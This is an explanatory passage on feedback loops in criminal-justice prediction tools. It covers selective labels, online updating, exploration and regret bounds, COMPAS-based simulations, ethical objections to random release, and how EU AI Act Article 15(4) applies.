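Online learning does not remove a tool's influence from its data. In Hardt's model with *β* = 0.5, a group with an underlying rearrest rate of 40% had a stable score of 80%. Under the online rule, the average prediction approaches the same 80%, and with *η* = 0.05 the gap halves about every 27 outcomes. After 100 outcomes, the average prediction would be about 77%.

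Online learning also cannot fill gaps in the data. Suppose a court releases everyone with a predicted risk below 50% and detains everyone else. One group of defendants has a true risk of 30%, but a tool trained on old records predicts 60%. The court detains the whole group, so it never sees outcomes that could correct the prediction. The prediction stays at 60% however often the developers update the tool. If the tool instead underestimates a group's risk, updating corrects the error, because the court releases the group's members and sees how many are rearrested.

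Frequent updates can even create a permanent error. Suppose a group's true risk is 45% and the prediction is exactly right. Two rearrests in a row, which happen about one time in five, raise the prediction to 47.8% and then 50.4%. The court then stops releasing the group, so it sees no new outcomes that could correct the error. Two rearrests would barely change the prediction of a model fitted to several hundred cases at once.

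Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a cut-off that starts out too strict and a learning method that changes its rule only after making errors on the people it accepted. If the rule makes no such errors, it never changes, and the people it wrongly refuses stay refused. Some learning methods can avoid this by extrapolating from accepted people to refused ones, but the extrapolation may be poor. They also simulated lending by a new bank with 10,000 applicants, based on American credit scores. When the bank started with a minimum score of 650 or more, the model it learned led to essentially useless decisions, and more data would not have helped.

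### Exploration and regret

The usual remedy is exploration: making some decisions partly at random to see outcomes that would otherwise be missing. If the court releases ten people a year at random from the group with the mistaken 60% prediction, police will rearrest about three of them. Those ten outcomes lower the prediction to 48% on average, and the court can then release the whole group. With so few cases, bad luck could easily delay the correction by a year or more.

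Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, the total loss from a series of decisions minus the loss from the best single choice in hindsight:

*R*<sub>*T*</sub> = Σ *ℓ*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>) − min<sub>*a*</sub> Σ *ℓ*(*a*, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the decision in case *t*, *o*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the person would do if released, and *ℓ* is the loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for releasing someone whom police then rearrest, 1 for detaining someone whom they would not have rearrested, and 0 otherwise. Detaining all 100 people then gives a total loss of 70 a year, and releasing them all gives a loss of 30. The fixed cut-off adds 40 to the regret each year, for a total of 400 after ten years. Exploration has a regret of 36 in its first year and adds none after that if the prediction falls below 50% and stays there.

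Ensign and colleagues' second paper on the subject, *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), gives guarantees of this kind for parole and patrols. They compare parole to a problem called apple tasting, in which a grower can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it, and then cannot sell it. Similarly, a parole board can find out whether someone would reoffend only by releasing them. In their method, the board releases everyone an online classifier predicts will not reoffend, and releases each of the others with a small probability *q*.

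The best value of *q* balances two costs. Over *T* cases, the random releases cause at most *qT* extra mistakes. But if *q* is small, the board is slow to discover that it is detaining people unnecessarily. A classifier that would make *M* mistakes of this kind if it saw every outcome makes about *M*/*q* of them when it sees only a share *q*. The sum *qT* + *M*/*q* is smallest when *q* = √(*M*/*T*), and it then equals

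2√(*TM*).

The full guarantee also counts the classifier's own mistaken releases. With 10,000 cases and an *M* of 100, the board would randomly release 10% of the people predicted to reoffend, and the formula allows up to 2,000 mistakes, or 20% of cases. With a million cases and the same *M*, the share released at random falls to 1%, and the limit on mistakes falls to 2% of cases.

This guarantee is much weaker for real parole decisions, because *M* is unlikely to stay at 100. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that the method assumes a person's recorded features fully determine the outcome. If chance plays a part, the classifier keeps making mistakes however much it learns. If it wrongly detains people in 10% of cases, the formula allows mistakes in 63% of cases, which is worse than tossing a coin. Ensign and colleagues also give a guarantee without this assumption. It compares the board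 only with one that releases everybody or one that releases nobody, and the average regret per case roughly halves each time the number of cases quadruples.

Police cannot count the crimes their patrols miss. Ensign and colleagues assume that each officer can catch at most one crime a day. Suppose three districts have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, and the police send them 1, 3 and 0 officers. They miss five crimes, and two officers catch nobody. With seven crimes and four officers, the number of missed crimes is always three more than the number of officers who catch nobody, however the police divide them. A department can count those officers, so it can reduce missed crimes by reducing their number. The resulting bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of days. If residents reported every crime, the bound would be about five times smaller for a force of 100 officers, ignoring constants.

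A method can have low regret without matching patrols to the distribution of crime. In the earlier example with discovery rates of 10% and 11%, such a method would eventually send the officer to the second district almost every day, much as the urn model did. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that learning each district's crime rate is a different goal from catching the most crime.

### Choosing whom to release

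Releasing defendants by coin flip would produce representative data, but Kilbertus and colleagues reject this as unethical. They prove that it is also unnecessary, as long as the release rule gives every kind of person some chance of release. Developers can then weight each outcome by the inverse of that chance, the same correction described earlier for patrols. With enough data, they can get as close as they like to the best rule.

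One of their rules explores only by accepting more people. Let *s* be a score that is positive when the model favours release. The chance of release is

1 if *s* ≥ 0, and 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>) if *s* < 0.

The rule releases everyone the model favours. A person just below the cut-off has almost a 50% chance of release, one with a score of −2 has a 12% chance, and one with a score of −4 has a 2% chance. The rule therefore explores mostly among borderline cases. The drawback is again the very large weights, about 55 for an outcome with a 2% chance of being observed.

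Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, put a limit on the harm from exploration in each round. They divide people into those whose features have appeared often enough among past outcomes and those whose features have not. A classifier decides the familiar cases, and the institution accepts a small random sample of the others. It can favour people who look promising, or groups that past decisions left out. The sample size depends on *α*, the largest acceptable share of failures among everyone accepted, and on a stricter limit *α*<sub>0</sub> for the familiar cases:

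random acceptances = familiar acceptances × (*α* − *α*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *α*).

Suppose a court will tolerate a rearrest rate of 15% among released defendants and keeps the rate among familiar cases to 10%. For every 1,000 familiar defendants it releases, it can also release 58 unfamiliar ones, because the overall rate would stay below 15% even if police rearrested all 58.

Keswani and colleagues prove that, with enough cases per round, the method very probably stays within the limit. They also prove that its decisions on familiar cases get worse by at most a small margin for any group, and that the classifier approaches the best one the limit allows. The number of cases required grows with the number of possible combinations of features, so a small county could have far too few. The proofs assume that the institution's original rule met the limit.

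They tested the method on income and credit data, not on recidivism. In the income data, its four versions earned between 71,500 and 74,700 per round on average, compared with 71,100 for a classifier retrained without deliberate exploration and 44,900 for Kilbertus and colleagues' method. The gain over ordinary retraining is small compared with the variation between runs. In the credit data, Kilbertus and colleagues' method earned slightly more than any version of the new method, but 24% of the people it accepted were bad risks, compared with 11% for the new method.

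### Tests built from COMPAS records

Two of the methods have been tested on recidivism data, both using ProPublica's records of people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. Kilbertus and colleagues repeatedly drew people from these records, used each rule to choose whom to release, and revealed the two-year rearrest outcome only for those released. The fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring rules soon overtook it, and by round 100 their total benefit was higher, even counting their early mistakes. They also had smaller differences in release rates between white defendants and others.

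The test treats the Broward County records as complete, although Kilbertus and colleagues say the records are probably missing some outcomes. The time scale is also a problem. A court that waited two years for the outcomes of each round would take two centuries to reach round 100. It could use fewer, larger rounds, but the law and the population would still change while it waited.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models people as changing in response to decisions. It also shows that an institution can miss its own unfairness if it checks only the people it accepted. One common fairness test compares the share of each group's suitable people who are accepted. If the test covers only accepted people, that share is 100% in every group, so the groups always appear equal.

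Their method predicts the missing outcomes and limits how far errors in those predictions could distort the measured gap between groups. If a court detains half of one group and overestimates those people's chance of staying out of trouble by 20 percentage points, it overstates the whole group's rate by 10 points. To keep the true gap to at most five points, for example, the court keeps the measured gap and the possible distortion each below 2.5. This guarantee holds with high probability if everyone the court might detain had some chance of release under an earlier version of the rule.

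The recidivism test is a simulation. Valdrighi and colleagues used the COMPAS records to set the starting mix of ages and prior offences among Black and white defendants, and the chance of reoffending for each combination. The only change over time is that people who reoffend after release move up to the next category of prior offences. Each method starts with 1,000 points, gains 0.1 for each successful release and loses 0.9 for each release followed by reoffending. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' shares of correct decisions.

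| Method | Average gap | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises points only | 9 percentage points | 999 |
| Existing fairness method, sees outcomes of released people | 6 | 839 |
| Same method, sees all outcomes | 8 | 920 |
| New method | 5 | 991 |
| New method, never releases people it gives less than a 25% chance | 2 | 956 |

The version in the last row is the most realistic for courts because it never randomly releases the people it rates as most dangerous. This breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, but the version still had the smallest gap. However, the existing method did worse on fairness when it had every outcome, so the differences partly reflect how the researchers tuned each method. No method finished with more than 1,000 points, so a court that released nobody would have scored at least as well. The simulation does not deduct points for unnecessary detention, and Valdrighi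 and colleagues warn that it does not fully represent the justice system.

### Objections to random decisions

Detaining people at random would be indefensible, and a court would learn nothing from it about how people behave after release. Some rules that researchers have studied occasionally refuse people whom the model favours. A rule that explores only by releasing more people avoids this, so no defendant is worse off than under the cut-off alone.

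Random release still exposes the public to some risk. In the earlier example, about three of the ten people released would be rearrested, and their victims would not have agreed to take part. A court can limit the danger by choosing people near the cut-off, excluding those charged with the most serious offences and capping the number of releases, but it learns nothing new about the groups it excludes. Released defendants also bear some risk, since anyone who reoffends faces a new charge and a longer record. Keswani and colleagues raise a similar worry about lending to people who cannot repay.

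The objection that random release treats people unequally is harder to answer. A random number could decide which of two defendants with identical files goes home. Defenders can reply that outcomes already depend on which judge a defendant happens to get, and Ensign and colleagues suggest using this variation instead of deliberately releasing people at random. The variation helps little with the most serious crimes, since few judges may be willing to release someone convicted of murder. A lottery also gives similar people the same chance of release, while a mistaken cut-off denies release to every member of a group. But a defendant who loses the lottery stays in jail for a reason unrelated to the case, and a judge may have a legal duty to give a better one. Kilbertus and colleagues note that exploration does not strictly require randomness, because a court could release every *n*th person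 below the cut-off. That would be easier to audit but no less arbitrary for the people who stayed in jail.

Online updating can also treat identical defendants inconsistently. In the example of the group with a 45% risk, the court would release a defendant just before the second rearrest and detain an identical defendant just after it. The second defendant's lawyer would have to challenge a score that changed because of a stranger's conduct. The simplest solution is to keep each version of the tool fixed for a set period and record which version produced each score. Kilbertus and colleagues' method already keeps each version fixed for a period, because they consider updates after every decision impractical. Courts would lose little, since recidivism outcomes take years to arrive and exploration works just as well with batch retraining.

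Exploration is easier to justify for patrols. A department could assign, say, a tenth of its patrols at random across all districts and use the forecast for the rest. Sending an officer to a different street does not by itself put anyone in jail, and the department gets records of what officers find the same day. However, officers would spend less time in places where the forecast predicts more crime, and residents of quiet areas may face more stops. Neither random patrols nor random releases correct for uneven detection.

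### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) places these loops among the causes of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives.

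The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These include systems used in law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment also clarifies a grace period for some systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

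Article 15(4) does not mention exploration or say which measures are appropriate. Its wording clearly covers online learning, but it is less clear whether a tool "continues to learn" if developers refit it every few years. A developer could try to avoid the duty by never updating the model, but the model would then become outdated. Even a fixed formula can be part of a feedback loop, through defendants' criminal records.

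Monitoring may also be difficult. The Act requires providers to watch for problems after a system is in use, but one of its recitals excludes sensitive operational data held by police. If that exclusion covered patrol locations, a provider could see where officers had recorded crime but not where they had patrolled.
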